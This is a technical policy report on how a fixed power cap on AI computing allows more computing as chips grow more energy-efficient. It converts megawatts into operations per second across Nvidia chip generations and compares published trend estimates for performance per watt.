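# How a fixed power cap on AI computing loosens as chips become more energy-efficient

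## What a power cap on AI computing is and why it loosens

A power cap on AI computing is a legal or treaty limit, in megawatts, on the electricity that AI computing may draw at any moment. It is meant to limit the computing itself, which developers of the most capable AI systems need in large amounts. Computers need electricity, so limiting electricity should also limit computing. But each generation of chips performs more operations with the same electricity, so a fixed cap allows more computing every year. That growth is called cap erosion below.

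### What a megawatt measures

Large AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Training and using a model both require vast numbers of multiplications and additions, and a chip's peak capacity is the number of these operations it can perform per second. Peak capacity depends on the number format, which is the count and layout of bits used for each number. Common formats are BF16 (16 bits), FP8 (8 bits) and FP4 (4 bits), and fewer bits allow more operations for the same energy. Analysts often compare different makes of chip by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

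Power is the rate at which energy is used. One watt is one joule per second, and a megawatt is a million watts. A data center that draws 100 megawatts for a day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours of energy. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) equates 2 gigawatts (2,000 megawatts) with the needs of 1.6 million homes, or 800 homes per megawatt. It puts the largest data center of 2010, in downtown Chicago, at 100 megawatts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expected in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

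The same distinction applies to computing. Peak capacity is a rate, while a training run, the process that sets a model's internal parameters, requires a total number of operations. Doubling the capacity halves the time the same run takes. A power cap therefore limits how fast a party can accumulate operations but does not limit the size of any single run. A party can still carry out a very large run if it is willing to wait or to devote all its chips to that run.

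A cap can limit either IT power or the power of the whole facility. IT power is what servers, memory and networking draw. Facility power also includes cooling and the electricity lost on the way to the machines. Facility power divided by IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. For example, a site that takes 120 megawatts from the grid to run 100 megawatts of equipment has a PUE of 1.2. The calculations below assume the simplest kind of cap, a single limit on each party's IT power.

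### Why negotiators would count watts

A large data center is hard to hide. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger argues in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 post on the blog Continuations, that sites of a gigawatt or more are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants because they are visible from space and have unmistakable power and heat signatures. Without going inside, an inspector can still learn something from a site's substation and the heat off its roof.

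Physical infrastructure also limits electricity supply at this scale. To exceed its cap by a wide margin, a party would need generators, transmission lines and transformers, which take time to build. Even without a treaty, American projects face tightening constraints from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

Under a power cap, a watt also counts the same whether it feeds an Nvidia GPU or an Ascend, so two governments that buy from rival suppliers can measure compliance without agreeing on how many of one chip equal one of the other. But equal caps give more computing to the party with the more efficient chips, an advantage that the other party's negotiators will notice.

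Outside observers also get only a rough estimate of a site's power draw from its heat and grid connections, and they learn much less about what the machines are doing with that power. They may not notice small sites at all.

### Limits in gigawatts and limits in operations

Wenger made the clearest proposal for a limit in gigawatts in a post written ahead of Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit to the United States. Under the proposal, the US and China would agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centers can be built. Wenger argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, depends heavily on massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse agreement would delay it significantly. The verification measures are borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation. Governments would declare their gigawatt-scale sites, account for processors and memory, and admit inspectors.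 Other countries could join, and the agreement might let them build more to serve their own populations.

The post gives no figure for the limit and, more seriously, does not discuss chip efficiency. Under a limit on additional gigawatts, owners of existing sites could still replace old chips with more efficient ones at the same wattage, and any new capacity the agreement permits will use the best chips then on sale.

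Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (November 2025) instead set limits in operations in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can proceed safely. The treaty, written for a coalition led by the US and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. For further training of an existing model, the prohibition would start at 10^23. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility.

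The hardware rule supports the training rule by making large illegal runs slow. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so an illegal run of that size on unmonitored chips is hardly worth attempting. The hardware rule protects the lower thresholds less, because the same cluster would reach 10^23 operations in about five months and 10^22 in about two weeks.

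In this draft, Scher and colleagues list monitoring power consumption as one way to locate chips. Power monitoring alone could not be enough at the scale they chose, because sixteen H100s fit into two servers that draw at most about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as 16 homes. Wenger's gigawatt sites draw 50,000 times as much. The draft gets its precision by requiring far more intrusive verification, including ongoing physical access to chips, at least at first.

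A limit on operations loosens as algorithms improve but not as hardware becomes more efficient, because a run of 10^24 operations is the same size on any chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall by a factor of three each year, which is one reason their draft restricts research as well as computing. The draft also includes a procedure for changing the thresholds. A power cap loosens with both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. If chips deliver 40% more operations per watt each year and a given capability needs a third as many operations, the capability within reach of a fixed number of megawatts grows as if computing had multiplied by about 4.2 in a year. In this report, "cap erosion" refers only to the hardware part.

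As of December 2026, no known treaty text, signed or draft, caps AI computing in megawatts, and no known law sets such a cap in order to slow AI. Several measures are similar in some respects. Senator Bernie Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would halt construction of new US data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards, according to Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Lawmakers move to halt US data center boom* (2026). Like Wenger's limit, it would appear to leave room for better chips in existing buildings. Singapore and Ireland have paused or constrained data centers, but they did so because of strain on the grid, according to Villpress' *White House Pushes Voluntary Data Center Pact*. The White House's pact with technology companies concerns electricity prices, and its language is nonbinding (Long and Behr, *What to know about Trump's AI deal*, 2026).

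A US export regulation of January 2025, since rescinded, came close to setting national caps on computing. It counted processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives the limit for a country in the middle tier as 790 million units of processing performance in chips imported between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. More energy-efficient chips would not have loosened this limit, because each chip counted against it in proportion to its performance.

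Most of the 2026 debate about slowing AI uses units other than power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next one, and the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Other plans limit shares of computing. According to ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, compute-based plans, including Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), often call for developers to keep research below 20% of their computing. This limit also loosens, because a fixed share of a growing total grows too.

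The politics of a cap are unsettled, as are its units. In September, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) observed that industry had yet to agree on what "paced" development would mean, that the science of verification was nascent, and that Beijing had rejected the idea of slowing down. In November, President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to set up guardrails for AI, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (*特朗普稱中美同意為AI設防護機制*, 2026). A limit on power is only one of many forms those guardrails could take.

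### How an unchanged cap allows more computing

Everything that follows rests on one identity:

computing allowed = power × performance per watt × utilization

The cap limits power, measured in watts. Performance per watt is the number of operations per second that the equipment delivers for each watt it draws, which is the same as operations per joule because a watt is a joule per second. Any such figure has to come with its number format and an account of what the watts include, because a chip alone draws less power than its share of a whole server's total. Utilization is the share of peak operations that a real workload achieves. It falls short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

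Suppose a party is capped at 100 megawatts, its equipment delivers 1 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each watt of IT power, and utilization is 50%. It could perform 5 × 10^19 operations per second. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The capped party could repeat that run in about 22 hours.

The cap fixes only power, the first of the three factors. Utilization can rise, but a party that starts at 50% can at most double it. Performance per watt can keep compounding for years. If it grows by 40% a year (the evidence for this rate comes later) and the other two factors stay constant, a party can do 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times the original computing after two years, and 5.4 times after five, without using more power or breaking the agreement. The DeepSeek-R1 run would by then take about four hours.

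That example assumes that the party's whole stock of chips improves at once. In practice, a party usually runs a mix of old and new chips. Frontier efficiency is the performance per watt of the best chip a party can obtain in a given year, while fleet-average efficiency is the performance per watt of all the chips it is running. If a party splits its power equally between old chips and new ones that are twice as efficient, its fleet average is 1.5 times the old level. The fleet average determines how much computing the cap allows today, and frontier efficiency indicates where the fleet average is heading.

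If two parties have equal power caps, the one with more efficient chips can do more computing. The efficiency ratio is one party's performance per watt divided by the other's, and if both use their caps fully, it is also the ratio of their computing capacities. The absolute margin is the difference between those capacities, in H100-equivalents or operations per second. The margin can grow even when the ratio stays the same. Suppose the cap allows one party 1 million H100-equivalents and the other 500,000. If both improve their efficiency by 40% a year, the ratio is still 2 after five years, but the margin has grown from 500,000 H100-equivalents to about 2.7 million. Which measure matters more depends on what the parties fear.

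The direct remedy for erosion is to lower the cap as chips improve. A constant-compute schedule is a series of reductions sized to keep the allowed computing the same from year to year. To design one, or to judge whether a cap without one will hold, a cap-setter has to answer these questions in order:

1. How much computing does the proposed number of megawatts allow on the day it takes effect, given where the meter sits and which number format the parties count in?
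2. How fast does frontier efficiency improve, and for how long can it keep doing so?
3. How quickly will the chips in use catch up with the frontier, and how much more can operators get out of the chips they have?
4. What does the same cap give to each party, if one buys from Nvidia and the other from Huawei?
5. Will the gap between them widen, as a ratio or as a margin?
6. How large would the yearly reductions have to be to offset the gains?
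7. Who may change the number, on what evidence, and what happens to the cap if the parties cannot agree?

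## Converting a megawatt limit into computing capacity

A cap of 100 megawatts of IT power allows about 78 exaFLOP/s with servers built on Nvidia's H100, or about 124 exaFLOP/s with racks of the next generation, the GB200. One exaFLOP/s is 10^18 floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications, per second. Both figures are peak rates in the BF16 number format. Using a different format, power rating or definition of IT power can change either figure by a factor of two or more, even if the equipment is the same.

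### The conversion, step by step

1. Divide the power of the whole facility by its PUE to get IT power. If the cap already limits IT power, skip this step.
2. Subtract the power that networking, storage and host processors draw. Host processors are the ordinary CPUs that feed work to the accelerators.
3. Divide the remainder by the power of one accelerator to get the number of accelerators.
4. Multiply by the peak operations per second of one accelerator, in a stated number format.
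5. Multiply by utilization to get achieved operations per second.

Analysts usually merge steps 2 and 3. They divide IT power by the power of a complete server or rack, then multiply by the number of accelerators in each one. This gives the same answer as long as they don't subtract the host processors' power a second time.

The first step depends on where IT electricity is measured. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) defines PUE with IT electricity measured at the plug, so everything inside the server counts as IT. That includes the 12 fan modules in Nvidia's DGX H100 server. The compute trays of the newest rack, Vera Rubin, have no fans because liquid carries off all their heat, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Pumps and cooling equipment outside the rack remove the heat instead, and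 their electricity counts as overhead in PUE. Removing the fans therefore frees some power for computing under a cap on IT power, but under a cap on facility power it does so only if the new cooling uses less electricity than the old.

Nvidia has published a breakdown of a site that takes 100 megawatts from the grid. Facility overhead takes 20 megawatts, which implies a PUE of 1.25. Losses in the racks take another 10, and Nvidia deducts 10 more for failures, restarts and saving checkpoints, leaving 60 for the AI workload. Only the facility overhead belongs in step 1, because the power rating of a server or rack normally includes its own losses, and time lost to failures is part of utilization.

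### 100 megawatts of H100s and of GB200s

A DGX H100 server holds eight H100s and has a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. The eight chips account for 5.6 kilowatts of that, at 700 watts each. Host processors, memory, network cards and fans take the rest. With 100 megawatts of IT power:

100,000 kW ÷ 10.2 kW = 9,804 servers

9,804 × 8 = about 78,400 chips

78,400 × 989 teraFLOP/s = about 78 exaFLOP/s

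The GB200 NVL72 is a rack that links 72 accelerators and 36 host processors closely enough to work as a single large accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives its performance as 180 petaFLOP/s and its total power draw as 145 kilowatts. About 690 of these racks, with about 49,700 accelerators, fit under the same cap and provide about 124 exaFLOP/s (690 × 180 petaFLOP/s). Capacity under the cap has therefore risen from 78,000 to 125,000 H100-equivalents, with fewer chips. Performance per watt has risen from 0.78 to 1.24 trillion operations per second.

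That 1.6-fold gain is probably too low, because the two power figures cover different equipment. The 145 kilowatts include a share of the networking and storage outside the rack, while the 10.2 kilowatts cover only the server itself. Nvidia's *Inference power pilot*, a guide for data center operators, budgets 125 kilowatts for the GB200 rack alone. On that basis the cap allows 144 exaFLOP/s, a gain of 1.86 times. The research firm SemiAnalysis includes a share of host processors, network cards and cooling for both generations. Its *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists 1.37 kilowatts per chip and its *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists 1.87, which implies a gain of 1.85 times. People setting a cap should therefore use about 1.85 for the growth between these two generations. The 124 exaFLOP/s remains the better estimate of what a GB200 fleet can do under the cap, since a working cluster needs its network.

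### Four generations in three formats

Two newer racks, the GB300 and Vera Rubin, have the same 72-chip layout as the GB200. The GB300 is an upgraded GB200, and Vera Rubin is the generation now in full production. Nvidia budgets 135 kilowatts for the GB300 rack and rates the Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts on its highest power setting. Neither figure includes the network outside the rack, so the table adds 20 kilowatts to each, which is the gap between the GB200's all-in figure and its rack budget. This allowance is rough and probably low for Vera Rubin, which has twice the network bandwidth per chip.

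What 100 megawatts of IT power allows, at rated power and peak dense performance:

| System | Power per unit | Chips | BF16 (exaFLOP/s) | FP8 (exaFLOP/s) | FP4 (exaFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (petabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 10.2 kW | 78,400 | 78 | 155 | not supported | 263 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 145 kW | 49,700 | 124 | 248 | 497 | 397 |
| GB300 NVL72 | about 155 kW | 46,500 | 116 | 232 | 697 | 372 |
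| Vera Rubin NVL72 | about 247 kW | 29,100 | 117 | 510 | 1,020 | 567 |

Measured on the same racks, the cap has loosened about twofold since the GB200 in FP8 and FP4, but not at all in BF16.

The difference comes from how Nvidia used its silicon. Chu and colleagues explain that Rubin's arithmetic units are twice as wide as Blackwell's for FP8 and FP4 but no wider for BF16. Dense FP8 and FP4 performance per chip is therefore about 3.5 times the GB200's, while BF16 performance is only 1.6 times as high and the rack's power is more than 1.6 times as high. They interpret this as a bet that most training and inference will move to the shorter formats. Nvidia had made a narrower version of this choice with the GB300. In SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the chip's FP8 and BF16 figures equal the GB200's and only FP4 is higher, yet its power rating rose from 1,200 to 1,400 watts. Under a power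 cap, replacing GB200s with GB300s would therefore slightly reduce the computing capacity of anyone training in FP8.

Developers have been moving to lower-precision formats as new hardware supports them, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps data on more than 180 accelerators. BF16 is therefore a poor choice for tracking cap erosion from here on, because it would show a cap holding steady while the computing that developers use doubles. FP4 has no H100 baseline, but FP8 does. Of the three formats, FP8 is the shortest that all four systems support, and it gives a usable series of 155, 248, 232 and 510.

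A count in H100-equivalents also depends on the number format. The Vera Rubin fleet in the table amounts to 118,000 H100-equivalents in BF16 and 258,000 in FP8, so a treaty that uses this unit still has to specify the format.

### Dense and sparse figures

Chipmakers often publish a second, higher peak that assumes sparsity. The hardware can skip multiplications by zero, so its theoretical peak doubles if a developer forces two of every four values in a model to be zero. Chu and colleagues report that few developers did this because the rigid pattern reduces accuracy. The conversion should therefore use the dense peak, which assumes no skipping.

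Finding the dense figure takes care because Nvidia reports throughput differently across products. For the GB200 rack, it lists 360 petaFLOP/s of BF16 with sparsity, so the dense figure is half that, or 180. Halving doesn't work for the GB300's FP4 throughput, which Nvidia lists as 1,440 petaFLOP/s with sparsity and 1,080 without, so half the sparse figure would be a third too low. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia gives dense figures for BF16, FP8 and FP4 training (288, 1,260 and 2,520 petaFLOP/s) and a sparse figure only for FP4 inference (3,600 petaFLOP/s).

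That last number depends on a newer technique, in which Rubin detects zeros in the data as it computes and skips them without changing the model. The gain therefore varies with the number of zeros in the data. Chu and colleagues expect this technique to be used more widely than the old method, but they report that many engineers doubt it will work well. Until someone measures the gain on common workloads, 2,520 is the safer figure.

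### Rated and measured power

A server's power rating is a planning limit, set so that wiring and cooling can handle the worst case, and actual draw is lower. Newkirk and colleagues combined measurements from an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published data from training runs on up to 64 such servers, for a total of about 117,000 readings. The most demanding language-model runs averaged 7.7 to 7.8 kilowatts per server, 76% of the 10.2-kilowatt rating. Image-classification runs averaged between 4.6 and 6.8 kilowatts. The highest single reading was 8.76 kilowatts, and a stress test of all processors at once drew a steady 8.4 kilowatts. An idle server still drew 1.8 kilowatts.

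If a regulator enforces the cap with a meter, it is looser from the first day because servers draw less than their rated power. At 7.8 kilowatts per server, 100 megawatts can run 12,800 servers instead of 9,800, or 31% more. But the cap defined earlier applies at any moment, so peaks matter as well as averages. Servers that train one model together tend to work and wait in step, so their peaks coincide. An operator who planned for the stress-test level would install about 11,900 servers, 21% more than the rating suggests. If inspectors instead count chips and multiply by rated power, the cap allows only 9,800 servers. An agreement has to specify which method applies, since metering adds as much capacity as roughly half a year or more of the efficiency growth assumed earlier.

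The 76% comes from H100 servers, most of them running short benchmarks, so it should not be assumed to hold for liquid-cooled racks. Published figures for those racks differ even more. In *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the server manufacturer Supermicro fits 1,152 Rubin chips into a 5-megawatt power budget. The 16 racks, at 227 kilowatts each, account for 3.6 megawatts, which leaves 1.4 megawatts for everything else. At this density a 100-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 chips, whereas Nvidia's own specification for a site that size lists 40,000 chips and 160 exaFLOP/s of BF16.

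Nvidia reaches the higher number with software that moves unused power between racks. Its illustrative scenario has 400 chips per megawatt of site power at a PUE of 1.1, which leaves 2.27 kilowatts of IT power for each chip and its share of the rack. A Rubin chip alone can draw 2.3 kilowatts on its highest setting, so the 40,000 chips cannot all run at that setting at the same time. The 160 exaFLOP/s figure is the sum of their individual peaks, which the site could not sustain at that setting. Sharing power between racks suits inference, where demand varies from rack to rack. Nvidia acknowledges that training offers less headroom.

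Computing capacity also depends on the chips' power setting. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin's highest setting raises rack power by 20% over the setting that Nvidia considers most efficient, but raises performance by much less. Several large operators already run their chips below maximum power for this reason. On the efficient setting, a Vera Rubin rack would draw about 189 kilowatts, or 209 with the network allowance. If the chips lost no speed, 100 megawatts would then allow 138 exaFLOP/s in BF16. The true figure lies between that and the table's 117, so BF16 capacity has barely grown since the GB200 on either setting.

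### Peak and achieved operations

Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report that 128 H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 in BF16 reached 34% utilization with software from January 2024 and 54% with software from December 2024. Meta achieved 41% when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. At Meta's rate, the 78 exaFLOP/s in the example would yield 32 exaFLOP/s in practice. A fleet of that size would still reach 10^24 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty prohibits training runs, in under nine hours.

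Chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed in shorter number formats. In the same tests, FP8 utilization rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. An H100's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak, but with the December software the achieved FP8 rate was only about 1.5 times the BF16 rate. The FP8 and FP4 columns in the table overstate the benefit of switching formats in roughly this way, and are more reliable for comparing chip generations within one format.

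Utilization also tends to be low when a chip is new, because its software is immature. In August 2025, more than a year after Nvidia announced the GB200, Patel and Nishball found that nobody had yet completed a large training run on it. Suppose a party's new GB200 racks started at 34% utilization while its rival's H100s had reached 54%. Under equal 100-megawatt caps, both would achieve about 42 exaFLOP/s, so the newer hardware would bring no advantage until its utilization improved.

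The power and utilization figures have to come from the same conditions, because chips draw less than their rated power partly when they are waiting rather than calculating. Combining measured power with peak operations gives 101 exaFLOP/s for the H100 fleet, a rate those servers could hardly sustain at 7.8 kilowatts each. Combining measured power with achieved operations gives about 42 exaFLOP/s (101 × 41%), the most realistic estimate of what a metered cap of 100 megawatts allows a party training on H100s. Combining rated power with peak operations gives 78 exaFLOP/s, which is cruder but can be calculated by anybody for a new chip from its specifications.

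### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

Arithmetic is usually the bottleneck in training, but when a model writes an answer, the bottleneck is more often memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read the model's parameters and the stored conversation. From the H100 to Vera Rubin, the bandwidth available under the cap grows by a factor of 2.2, compared with 3.3 for FP8 arithmetic. Anyone setting a cap mainly out of concern about how many AI agents a party can run should look at both columns.

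Neither column predicts how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a megawatt yields. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that GB300 racks deliver up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation on one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the table, the GB300 has only 1.5 times the H100's FP8 arithmetic per megawatt and 1.4 times its bandwidth. Even comparing the GB300's FP4 arithmetic with the H100's FP8 arithmetic raises the first ratio only to 4.5. Much of the remaining gain comes from linking 72 chips instead of eight, which lets a large model spread across the rack without slow connections between chips.

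The 25-fold figure is a vendor's best case, and the ratio changes with the model and with how quickly each user expects a reply. It still matters because peak arithmetic performance can severely understate how much a cap has loosened if the cap is meant to limit the amount of AI work done rather than the size of training runs. For such a cap, the parties would do better to track tokens per megawatt on a fixed set of models at a fixed response speed.

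### Common errors and how they show

Two checks catch most mistakes. The first is to divide the power of a full server or rack by the number of chips in it, multiply the result by the claimed number of chips, and see whether the total fits under the cap. The second is to recalculate the performance of both chip generations in the same number format, using only dense figures.

| Error | How it shows in a result for 100 MW |
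|---|---|
| Changing format between generations | H100s in BF16 against Vera Rubin in FP4 gives a 13-fold jump. Within one format the gain is 1.5-fold (BF16) or 3.3-fold (FP8). |
| Mixing sparse and dense figures | BF16 per rack appears to fall by 20% from GB200 (360, sparse) to Vera Rubin (288, dense). The dense figure rose by 60%. |
| Using the chip's power instead of the server's | The cap seems to hold 143,000 H100s and 141 exaFLOP/s. The servers for that many chips would need 182 MW. |
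| Including the network for one system only | GB300 at 135 kW shows 133 exaFLOP/s in BF16, better than GB200 at 145 kW, although its chips do the same BF16 arithmetic for more power. |
| Treating facility power as IT power | With a PUE of 1.2, the H100 result is 78 exaFLOP/s instead of 65. |
| Subtracting losses twice | A site with 80 MW of IT power appears to have 60, and its GB200 result falls from 99 to 74 exaFLOP/s. |
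| Counting dies as chips | Each Rubin chip contains two large pieces of silicon, and Nvidia once called the rack NVL144. Counting 144 full chips doubles every result. |
| Relying on specifications from a launch | Nvidia's early-2026 target for Rubin's memory bandwidth was 22 terabytes per second per chip, 15% above the 19.2 it now lists. |

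## Estimating how fast efficiency improves and how long it can continue

The best chips have gained about 40% in performance per watt each year, and anyone setting a cap should plan for 30% to 50%. After five years, an unchanged cap filled with the best chips would then allow between 3.7 and 7.6 times as much computing. Physical limits are too distant to prevent this. The main published estimate for conventional chips puts the limit at about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, which growth of 40% a year would not reach until about 2038.

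### Published trends

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 43 chips from 2010 to 2023. Their performance per watt doubled every 3.0 years (90% interval: 2.7 to 3.3), a growth rate of 26% a year. For wattage, the study used each chip's thermal design power (TDP), the heat its cooling system must be able to remove. For performance, it counted 32-bit operations (FP32) on the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units. Developers have since moved most training to shorter number formats on specialized matrix units, so this rate is now mainly of historical interest.

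Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that leading GPUs and TPUs doubled their performance per watt about every two years, measured in 16-bit operations on matrix units. The H100 reached 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt of chip power, and Meta's MTIA reached 2.1 trillion. The estimate predates firm power figures for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, but Epoch AI does not appear to have replaced it. Its *AI energy use* page, which has entries as recent as September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year.

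Whole systems have improved a little more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI when they started operating between 2019 and early 2025. Peak 16-bit performance per watt of total facility power grew 34% a year (90% interval: 25% to 43%). Nearly all of this growth came from better chips. Improvements in cooling and power delivery added less than 5% a year, and they would not loosen a cap on IT power, so the rate relevant to such a cap is between 28% and 34%.

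Google has published the longest record for a single family of chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares five generations by peak performance per watt of TDP. Relative to the TPU v2 (2017), the v3 (2018) achieved 1.8 times as much, the v4 (2021) 4.9 times, the v5p (2023) 5.2 times and Ironwood (2025) 29.3 times. That is an improvement of 52% a year, but the comparison uses BF16 for the first chip and FP8 for the last. Ironwood's peak performance is half as high in BF16, so the improvement measured in BF16 throughout is 14.7 times, or 40% a year.

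The rack figures in the previous section give another estimate. Between the H100 and Vera Rubin, about four years apart, performance per watt of IT power rose by 15% a year in BF16 and 40% a year in FP8, after adjusting the figures to count networking for both. Comparing FP8 on the H100 with FP4 on Vera Rubin would give 66% a year.

| Estimate | Equipment and power | Number format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
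|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 chips, TDP | FP32 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading chips, chip power | 16-bit | 40% | 2 years |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputers, facility power | 16-bit | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Jouppi and colleagues | Five TPU generations, TDP | BF16 throughout | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Jouppi and colleagues | Five TPU generations, TDP | BF16, then FP8 | 52% | 1.6 years |
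| H100 to Vera Rubin | Racks with network, IT power | BF16 | 15% | 5.0 years |
| H100 to Vera Rubin | Racks with network, IT power | FP8 | 40% | 2.1 years |

### Why the estimates differ

The number format matters most, as the gap between 15% and 40% for the same Nvidia racks shows.

Efficiency also depends on how much power the equipment around the chips uses. An H100 server draws 82% more power than its eight chips alone, while a Vera Rubin rack draws only 37% more than its 72 chips. This change alone raised system efficiency by about a third. Further gains from this source are limited, since removing all the remaining overhead would add at most another 37%.

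Studies of chips include a chip when it comes out, but studies of supercomputers include it only once somebody has built a large machine with it. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip rose by 60% a year in leading AI supercomputers, but this rate would overstate how fast a power cap loosens, because newer chips also draw more power.

All the rates in the table are based on peak performance. Google's data allow a partial check, and they suggest that efficiency in actual use improved more slowly. Jouppi and colleagues report the carbon emissions from electricity per operation actually performed. If the electricity was equally clean for each generation, energy per operation fell by a factor of 3.7 from the v5p to Ironwood, while peak performance per watt rose by a factor of 5.6. On the same assumption, efficiency in use grew by 42% a year from the v4 to Ironwood, compared with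 56% a year for peak performance per watt.

### The claim of 5.4 times for Rubin

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, calculates that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. The calculation uses results published by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, which SemiAnalysis had not verified. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia wrongly attributes the 5.4 figure to Nvidia, whose own headline figure from the same test is a tenfold gain.

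CoreWeave ran the model DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production Vera Rubin rack and measured the tokens generated per second for each megawatt. Rubin's advantage depends on how quickly each user receives text. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 with July 2026 software at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many near 200. The ratio reached 5.4 only at 300 tokens per second, where the GB300 could barely operate. They present 5.4 as the gain over the GB200 in the article's opening, but their detailed results show that the GB200 could not reach this speed at all.

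Nvidia's tenfold figure compares Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software, at about 150 tokens per second per user. SiliconANGLE reports that CoreWeave raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months by applying the same optimizations to it. Part of the tenfold gain therefore comes from newer software.

The test may also understate Rubin's gains. Rubin's larger and faster memory should help more when models are bigger and prompts are longer than those CoreWeave used. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports much larger gains on agentic coding, where an AI system works through a programming task in many steps. SemiAnalysis had yet to review those results when IT Brief covered them.

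Blackwell dates from 2024 and Rubin from 2026, so a twofold gain between them is 41% a year and a 5.4-fold gain is 132% a year. The lower rate fits both the peak FP8 figures and the results at ordinary response speeds, so it is the better estimate of how fast a cap loosens for training and most other work. The higher rate matters for a cap meant to limit very fast AI agents. At 300 tokens per second, moving from GB300s to Rubin would let a party run about five times as many agents on the same power.

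### Fitting a growth rate

The quickest method uses two chips:

yearly growth = (later efficiency ÷ earlier efficiency)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

It depends heavily on which two chips the analyst picks. A regression uses all of them:

1. Fix the number format and decide what the watts include.
2. List the performance per watt of the best chip in each generation, with its date.
3. Take the natural logarithm of each value.
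4. Fit a straight line through the logarithms against time. If its slope is g, the yearly growth is e^g − 1 and the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ g.

The slope for the five TPU scores in BF16 is 0.303, which gives growth of 35% a year. The first and last chips alone give 40%. With only five points, the 90% interval is wide, from 23% to 48%.

Efficiency has also improved unevenly. It rose by only 6% in total from 2021 to 2023, then by a factor of 2.8 in BF16 over the next two years. Someone who reviewed a cap in 2023 based on the latest chip generation would have concluded that the cap had almost stopped loosening. A trend estimate should cover at least three or four generations, and whoever sets the cap should expect sudden jumps even when the estimated average is right.

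Epoch AI's figures for leading chips, the TPU record in BF16 and Nvidia's racks in FP8 all support a central rate of 40% a year. The low rate of 30% is close to what Pilz and colleagues' result implies for IT power, and the high rate of 50% is close to the TPU record with one change of number format included. Over ten years, rates of 30%, 40% and 50% compound to about 14, 29 and 58 times the original computing, so a long agreement needs new estimates along the way.

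A cap might itself push efficiency growth toward the upper end of the estimated range. Jouppi and colleagues report that performance per watt has become more important than performance per dollar of total cost, because electricity for new data centers is hard to obtain. A binding cap would create the same shortage by law, giving chip designers more reason to give up speed or spend more on silicon to save power.

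### Where the gains come from

A chip uses most of its energy charging and discharging its transistors and wires. Each cycle uses C × V² of energy, where C is capacitance (the charge a component stores per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Designers can reduce the energy needed for each useful operation by making the components smaller, lowering the voltage, or charging fewer components.

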